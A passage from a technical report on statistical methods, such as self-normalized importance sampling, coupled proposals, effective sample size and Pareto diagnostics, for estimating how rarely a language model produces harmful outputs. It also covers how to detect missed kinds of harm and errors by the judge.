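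| Case | SNIS | Opposed pairs | Stratified SNIS | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 4.04 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| a = 0.5 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 3.56 | 2.00 |
| a = 0.9, with mismatch D = 10 | 26.3 | 45.3 | 23.0 | 22.4 |

Of 100 outputs at a = 0.9, 45 are harmful on average, whether or not SNIS is stratified. When a coin flip determines the model for each output, the harmful count typically varies by about 5, mostly because the unsafe model is used too often or too rarely. Stratification takes exactly 50 outputs from each model, which reduces the variation to about 2 and the typical error of the estimate from 20% to under 9%.

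Opposed pairing keeps the coin's randomness but pairs the outputs so that its effects cancel. If the unsafe model generates 30 of 50 numerator outputs, the safe model generates 30 of the denominator outputs, so both averages tend to be too high. Fixing the number of pairs in each arrangement would remove this randomness, lowering the relative variance to 0.74 at a = 0.9 and 4.44 at a = 0.5. Stratified SNIS still has slightly lower variance and doesn't need a second set of samples.

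The same method works for how an answer opens. If comparing one random number with a cutoff determines whether the answer starts by complying, an evaluator can draw half of these numbers from below the cutoff and half from above it, then use every output in both averages.

The last row of the table is probably closest to practice. When the weights of harmful outputs are very uneven, most of the error comes from the numerator. Pairing uses only half of the outputs to estimate the numerator, so opposed pairs do worse than ordinary SNIS in this case. A mismatch of D = 10 is mild compared with the toxic-story test, where the relative variance was about 130,000.

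Separate samples have the lowest variance in all three cases, but they depend on the unsafe model producing every important kind of harm. A mixture depends on this less if its safe half resembles the target, because that half can produce outputs that the unsafe model misses, though only as rarely as the target does.

Stratified SNIS isn't always the better choice outside rare-event problems. In Branchini and Elvira's regression test, the learned coupling had a lower median error than an SNIS mixture with a fixed number of draws from each proposal. Stratification works best when the two components produce different kinds of output, as an unsafe model and a refusing one do. In the regression, the two proposals could produce the same values, so fixing the number of draws from each removed less of the variation.

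### Counting the full cost

Sharing random numbers adds almost no computation to generating text. Most of the extra computation in a coupled estimate comes from the second output in each pair, which the evaluator has to generate and score. If the proposals are mixtures, the evaluator also has to compute every output's probability under both the safe and the unsafe model.

Opposed pairs require less judging, because only the numerator output is judged. This can change the ranking of the methods if the judge is a large model and the answers are short. At a = 0.9, the relative variance per judged output is 0.73 for stratified SNIS, which judges every output, 0.40 for opposed pairs, and 0.11 for separate samples, which also judge only the numerator outputs.

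Learning the coupling also requires model outputs. Suppose independent pairs need 1,000 outputs to reach the desired accuracy and a learned coupling cuts the variance by 20%, so that 800 are enough. For a single query, the coupling is then worthwhile only if learning it takes fewer than 200 outputs. If it worked equally well on all 313 StrongREJECT queries, learning it could take up to about 62,000 outputs and still be worthwhile. But different queries lead to different openings and different kinds of harm, so a coupling learned on a few of them might not work on the rest.

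### A test that would decide the matter

Branchini and Elvira tested coupled proposals on regression problems, and Benz and colleagues tested coupled text generation on comparisons between models. Neither experiment shows how well coupled proposals estimate a language model's harm rate. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny use the word "coupling" differently in an older paper on rare events, *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, where it is a technique for proving that ordinary importance sampling reduces the variance in certain random processes.

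A useful test would start with an open-weight model and ten queries whose harm rates are around 1 in 1,000. A million plain samples per query would contain about 1,000 harmful outputs, enough to estimate each rate to within about 3%. To simulate an unknown normalizing constant, the experimenters could multiply the target's probabilities by a hidden factor, which the ratio estimators would have to cancel.

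They would then fix the proposals before comparing couplings, since otherwise a better proposal could be mistaken for a better coupling. Every method should generate the same total number of outputs, say 1,000 per estimate, so a coupled method would get 500 pairs. The comparison should include ordinary SNIS, stratified SNIS, and independent separate samples with an equal split and with an optimized one. The coupled methods should include shared Gumbel noise, opposed openings and opposite mixture components. The outputs used to train a learned coupling should count toward the same total, or the results should state how many estimates it takes for the coupling to save as many outputs as its training used.

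Detecting a 20% difference in variance would take about 400 repetitions of each method if the estimates were roughly normal, which amounts to 400,000 outputs per method and query. Heavy-tailed weights would require more. The experimenters should also vary the length of the answers, since a coupling that works for 20-token replies may have no effect on a long reasoning trace.

A smaller pilot could show whether the full test is worth running. For fixed proposals, coupling can cut the variance of equally sized independent samples by at most a fraction equal to the correlation between R₁ and R₂. If the weights are not too uneven, 10,000 pairs are enough to measure this correlation with a standard error of about 0.01. A correlation of 0.05 would limit the reduction to 5%, too little to justify the effort of building the coupling. If the correlation were 0.5, the full test would be needed to see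 whether coupled pairs can beat stratified SNIS and separate samples.

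## How to tell whether an estimate can be trusted

An evaluator usually calculates an estimate and its error bar from the same draws. If those draws contain no example of an important kind of harm, the estimate is too low and the error bar too narrow, with no visible sign of either error. Checks on the weights catch some problems, but the evaluator needs new samples to detect a missed kind of harm.

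### Effective sample size

The most common check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Its formula doesn't include the harm indicator h. Plain sampling gives every output weight 1, so 500 plain samples have the maximum effective sample size of 500, even though they usually contain no harmful output when p = 1 in 10,000.

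*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to work by Kong in 1992. The formula is meant to approximate how many draws from the target would match the accuracy of SNIS. However, its derivation drops everything that depends on the quantity being averaged, and the result can never exceed n. In the two-class example, 1,000 draws from the best SNIS proposal are as accurate as 2.5 million plain samples, but the formula gives an effective sample size of 500.

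The remedy that Elvira and colleagues suggest is to use only the weighted harmful draws:

ESS_h = (Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ))² / Σ (w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ))².

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits the same idea to Owen. In the toy sample with three A's and two B's, the five harmful draws have an ESS_h of 3.9, because each A has four times the weight of each B.

The variance formulas turn ESS_h into an error bar. The squared relative standard error is about 1/ESS_h − 1/n for ordinary importance sampling and, when harm is rare, about 1/ESS_h + 1/ESS for SNIS. The standard ESS formula is therefore still useful for SNIS, as a measure of the noise in the denominator. The table applies both error formulas to 1,000 draws in the two-class example.

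| Harmful share s | ESS | ESS_h | Error, ordinary | Error, SNIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (plain sampling) | 1,000 | usually 0 | 316% | 316% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 990 | 0.3% | 32% |

For ordinary importance sampling, the standard score ranks the three proposals in exactly the wrong order.

### The largest weight and the shape of the tail

A simpler check is the share of the estimate that comes from its largest term, max w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ). In the toy sample, this share is 29%. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proposes a version that uses all the weights, averages the share over repeated samples, and compares that average with a threshold such as 1%.

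They prefer the largest-weight share to the estimated variance, which can be small because the sample is too small to include the large weights. In their example, they simulated 100 flips of a fair coin and reweighted the results to match a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large. The largest-weight share was high in small samples and fell steadily as the sample size grew.

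The Pareto check uses many large weights instead of one. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. With S draws, it uses the top S/5 or the top 3√S, whichever is fewer, which is about 95 for 1,000 draws. The fitted shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is.

| Fitted k | What it implies |
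|---|---|
| below 1/3 | very stable estimates |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | finite variance, but errors grow as k nears 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | infinite variance; usable if the largest weights are smoothed |
| 0.7 to 1 | impractically slow convergence and unreliable error bars |
| 1 or more | the weights have no finite mean |

Smoothing replaces the largest weights with values typical of the fitted tail. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a stricter limit for small samples, taken from the version that Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues published in 2024. For S draws, the limit is the lower of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), so it is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.63 for 500, and 0.7 above about 2,200.

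The Pareto-khat check is useful even though a language model with a maximum output length can't produce weights with infinite variance. The software guide *Pareto-khat diagnostics* explains that a finite sample from a finite-variance distribution can behave much as if the variance were infinite. Weights whose spread grows with output length are a likely example.

When estimating a harm rate, an evaluator should fit the harmful weights separately, and with SNIS should also fit the full set. Because the harm indicator h can be zero, the rule of Vehtari and colleagues would multiply each weight by √(1 + h²), which is 1.41 for harmful outputs and 1 for benign ones. In the two-class example at s = 0.5, this would raise harmful weights from 0.0002 to 0.00028 while benign weights stayed near 2, so the fitted tail would consist entirely of refusals. Twenty harmful draws are too few for the separate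 fit, since the tail would contain only four.

### A missed kind of harm

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the target's harmful outputs are of two equally common kinds. The proposal produces the first kind in half of its draws and the second kind in 1 in 10,000. The weights are then 0.0001 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second.

A run of 500 draws misses the second kind 95% of the time. Such a run contains about 250 harmful outputs, all with the same weight, and gives an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true rate. The apparent standard error is 4.5%. ESS_h is about 250, the largest term makes up 0.4% of the estimate, and the harmful weights have no tail, so the run passes every check above.

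In the other 5% of runs, the second kind of harm usually appears once. That one draw adds 0.5/500 = 0.001, ten times the true rate, which raises the estimate to 10.5 times the true rate. ESS_h falls to 1.1, and the largest term makes up 95% of the estimate. The estimate therefore fails the checks only in the runs where the second kind appears. An evaluator who discards that draw as an outlier is left with an estimate of about half the true rate.

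No other statistic calculated from the draws would help, because none could reliably distinguish the real target from one with half the harm rate. Suppose the alternative target never produces the second kind of harmful output and gives that probability to benign outputs instead. In 95% of runs, the evaluator would have the same 500 outputs and verdicts for both targets, with weights that differ by at most 0.005%.

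Checking whether the average weight is close to its true value of 1 doesn't help either. Missing the second kind lowers the expected average by only 0.00005, while the average's random error with 500 draws is about 0.045. It would take about 400 million draws for the random error to shrink to 0.00005.

Choi and Glynn give a general account of this failure. With too few draws from a poor proposal, the estimate settles near the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest. In the example, the run accurately estimates the rate of only the first kind of harm.

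### How many draws are enough

Relative variance is a strict standard, because a rare, huge weight can raise it enormously while most runs remain accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis instead ask how many draws make the estimate close to p with high probability. Their answer depends on

L = Σ q*(x) log(q*(x)/q(x)),

where q* is the target restricted to its harmful outputs. This is the divergence that the cross-entropy method tries to minimize. About exp(L) draws are necessary and sufficient for ordinary importance sampling. More precisely, exp(L + t) draws are enough and exp(L − t) are too few, once t is large compared with the variation of log(q*/q) among the target's harmful outputs.

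For plain sampling, exp(L) is 1/p, or 10,000 draws. In the two-class example, it is 1/s, or two draws when s = 0.5. These figures are order-of-magnitude guides to how many draws a rough estimate needs, and they don't guarantee an error within 10%.

The allowance for variation can matter more than L. In the example with two kinds of harm, L averages a log ratio of 0 for the first kind with 8.5 for the second, so exp(L) is only about 71, and 71 draws would nearly always miss the second kind.

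Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace this range with an exact condition. Across a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error goes to zero if and only if

w(x)/(np) → 0

for nearly all harmful outputs x drawn from the target. This ratio has a simple meaning. It is the amount that one appearance of x would add to the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate. For the second kind of harm it is 5,000/n, which is 10 at 500 draws and 0.02 at 250,000. The variance formula also gives 250,000 draws for a 10% error, only a quarter of what plain sampling needs, even though half of the proposal's outputs are harmful.

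Beh and colleagues also prove that a growing number of event draws is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate, so the 250 harmful outputs in the example are not evidence that the estimate is right. In a test case with normal distributions, the best normal proposal needs very few draws for a rough answer, but its weights have very heavy tails. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough samples to work.

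For SNIS, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result using the divergence between the whole target and the proposal. Their result concerns absolute error, so it is little help in judging estimates of rare harm. For example, plain sampling would appear to need almost no draws, however rare the harm is, because its divergence is zero.

Branchini and Elvira extend the theory to a particular quantity and to coupled pairs. Write R for the residual R₁ − R₂, the difference between a pair's numerator and denominator contributions, each scaled to average 1. They reweight the pairs in proportion to |R|, so that pairs contributing more to the error count for more, and define

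L_r = the average of log(|R| / E|R|) over the reweighted pairs.

Their Theorem 2.8 covers samples of at least exp(L_r + t) pairs. The probability of a relative error above ε is then at most

P(denominator below half its true value) + (2E|R|/ε) · [e^(−t/4) + 2P_r(log(|R|/E|R|) > L_r + t/2)],

where P_r is the probability under the reweighted pairs. Theorem 2.9 gives the converse. With at most exp(L_r − t) pairs, the sample probably lacks the pairs with the largest residuals, and the estimate is likely to be too low by more than ε. That conclusion requires a further term to be small, namely the chance that the remaining pairs happen to give a good estimate anyway.

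Coupling changes the residual, which affects both L_r and the average size E|R|. The values below follow from these definitions for the two-class example with both harmful shares at 0.5.

| Coupling | E\|R\| | exp(L_r) | Relative variance per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draws | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Independent draws | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposed pairing | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.00000004 |

L_r alone is not enough to choose a coupling, because shared draws and opposed pairing have the same L_r. L_r measures how much the error depends on rare pairs, and E|R| measures how large the residuals are.

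### Bias and small denominators

Because SNIS is a ratio, it has a small bias. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, prove that, under conditions on the weights, n times the bias approaches −E_q[w²(h − p)]. Dividing by p gives

relative bias ≈ (E_q[w²] − E[w | harmful])/n,

where the second average is over the target's harmful outputs. A proposal that oversamples harm makes that average small, so the bias is upward. In the two-class example it is about 1/((1 − s)n). With 100 draws at s = 0.5, that is 2%, against a typical random error of 20%.

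The formula fails when the denominator can come close to zero. With 100 draws at s = 0.9, it gives a bias of 10%, but the true bias is about 40%. Most of the difference comes from the rare runs that contain no benign output. Runs with only a few benign outputs are more common. With 1,000 draws at s = 0.99, a run contains ten benign outputs on average, but about 3% of runs contain four or fewer. In those runs, the estimated total weight is less than half its true value, so the estimated harm rate is more than twice the true rate.

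Deligiannidis and colleagues quote a general bound from earlier work, under which the bias is at most 12E_q[w²]/n for any quantity between −1 and 1. At s = 0.5 with 1,000 draws, the bound is 0.024, or 240 times the harm rate, while the actual bias is about 0.2% of the harm rate. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for rare events.

Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, reduce the bias while reusing the same draws and weights. Their method works through the draws in batches:

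1. Keep one output from the previous batch and add N − 1 fresh draws from the proposal.
2. Calculate the SNIS estimate for these N outputs.
3. Choose one of the N outputs, with probability proportional to its weight, to carry into the next batch.

If the carried output followed the target distribution exactly, the estimate in step 2 would be unbiased. Repeating step 3 brings the carried output's distribution closer to the target, so Cardoso and colleagues discard the early batches and average the rest.

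Their guarantee requires that no weight exceed M times the average. Each further batch then multiplies the bound on the bias by (2M − 1)/(2M + N − 2). With N = 100 and M = 2, as when the proposal is an equal mixture of the target and another distribution, that factor is 0.03. With M = 1,000 it is 0.95, and halving the bound takes about 14 batches. Discarding batches also raises the random error. The researchers reduce this error by shuffling the draws, repeating the calculation and averaging the results.

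For a single harm rate, a 2% bias hardly matters next to a 20% random error, but it does matter in an average over many queries. If all 313 StrongREJECT queries had the same harm rate and 100 draws each at s = 0.5, their average would have a random error of about 1.1% and still have a 2% bias. Reducing the bias doesn't correct the error from missing a kind of harm.

### Judge error

A judge that wrongly flags one benign answer in 1,000 is accurate by most standards. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches every harmful answer, the measured rate is

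0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 11 in 10,000. Ten of every eleven flagged outputs from the target are harmless. Missed harm does less damage, because a judge that overlooks 20% of harmful answers lowers the rate by only 20%.

Subtracting the false-positive rate works only if that rate is known very precisely. To get the harm rate to within 10%, the error in the false-positive rate must be below 1 in 100,000. Estimating it that precisely would take about ten million benign answers with reliable labels.

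Importance sampling doesn't remove this bias, and in short runs its effect varies widely from run to run. In the two-class example at s = 0.5, a benign output has 10,000 times the weight of a harmful one. A run of 1,000 draws has about 500 benign outputs. In 61% of such runs, there are no false positives and the estimate is close to the true rate. In the remaining runs, each false positive adds about 20 times the true rate to the estimate. The average estimate over many runs is again 11 in 10,000.

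The weights alone therefore don't show whether a flagged output is a false positive or the first appearance of a missed kind of harm, because either would be a single flagged output with an enormous weight.

### Checks that use new evidence

The most direct check for missed harm is a second proposal that misbehaves in a different way. Steering more strongly in the same direction will probably miss the same outputs, so a copy fine-tuned on other data, or a different way of suppressing refusals, is more promising. If the second proposal produced each of the two kinds of harm 30% of the time, 500 draws would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 3.7%. This would show that the first proposal's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too low, despite its 4.5% error bar.

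The second proposal's outputs can also test the first proposal directly. The evaluator calculates each harmful output's weight w under the first proposal, then computes w/(np), using the second estimate for p. A value of 10, as for the second kind of harm, means that sampling the output once would have added ten times the harm rate to the first estimate. This test needs only token probabilities, with no further generation or judging. Agreement between two proposals is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both may miss the same harmful outputs.

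Plain sampling does not have this problem, but it must produce enough harmful outputs to give a usable count. One option is to test the whole procedure against plain sampling on queries with harm rates near 1 in 1,000, where 100,000 plain samples give about 100 harmful outputs and a relative standard error of about 10%. This can validate the software and the weights, but the proposal could still miss some harmful outputs on rarer queries.

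Pooling queries extends the check to lower rates. Suppose the estimates for 300 queries average 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator draws 10,000 plain samples for each query. If the estimates are right, the expected total is 30 harmful outputs. If the proposals missed half the harm, the expected total is 60, and a count that high would occur only about once in a million times if the estimates were right. The total includes queries with no harmful output, which the comparison by Angell and colleagues had to leave out.

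Exact binomial intervals are better suited to small counts than the usual normal approximation, which gives an interval of zero width when the count is zero. An exact 95% interval contains every rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, each have a probability of at least 2.5%. Eight harmful outputs in 100,000 plain samples give an interval from 3.5 to 15.8 in 100,000, which rules out an importance sampling estimate of 2 in 100,000. These intervals apply only to plain counts, not to weighted draws. Repeated samples from one query are also not independent evidence about new queries.

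Plain sampling can also put an upper limit on the rate of a kind of harm that hasn't been seen. If 60,000 samples contain no example of it, its rate is probably below 5 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a second kind of harm as common as the first in the example would therefore take far fewer samples than the million needed to measure the harm rate to within 10%.

Finally, people should read the flagged outputs with the highest weights, working down until the unread ones contribute only a few percent of the estimate. This takes minutes when a few outputs dominate. Readers can check whether each output is harmful and whether the software recorded that output's probabilities correctly. They should set the rule for which outputs to read in advance, so that nobody reviews only the estimates that look too high.

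If a high-weight output is a false positive, the evaluator corrects the verdict. If the output is harmful, deleting it would hide the harm, but keeping it leaves an estimate that depends on one draw, so the evaluator should build a proposal that produces that kind of output often and rerun the estimate. Readers should also check some high-weight outputs that the judge marked benign, because a judge that misses a whole kind of harm will miss it under every proposal.
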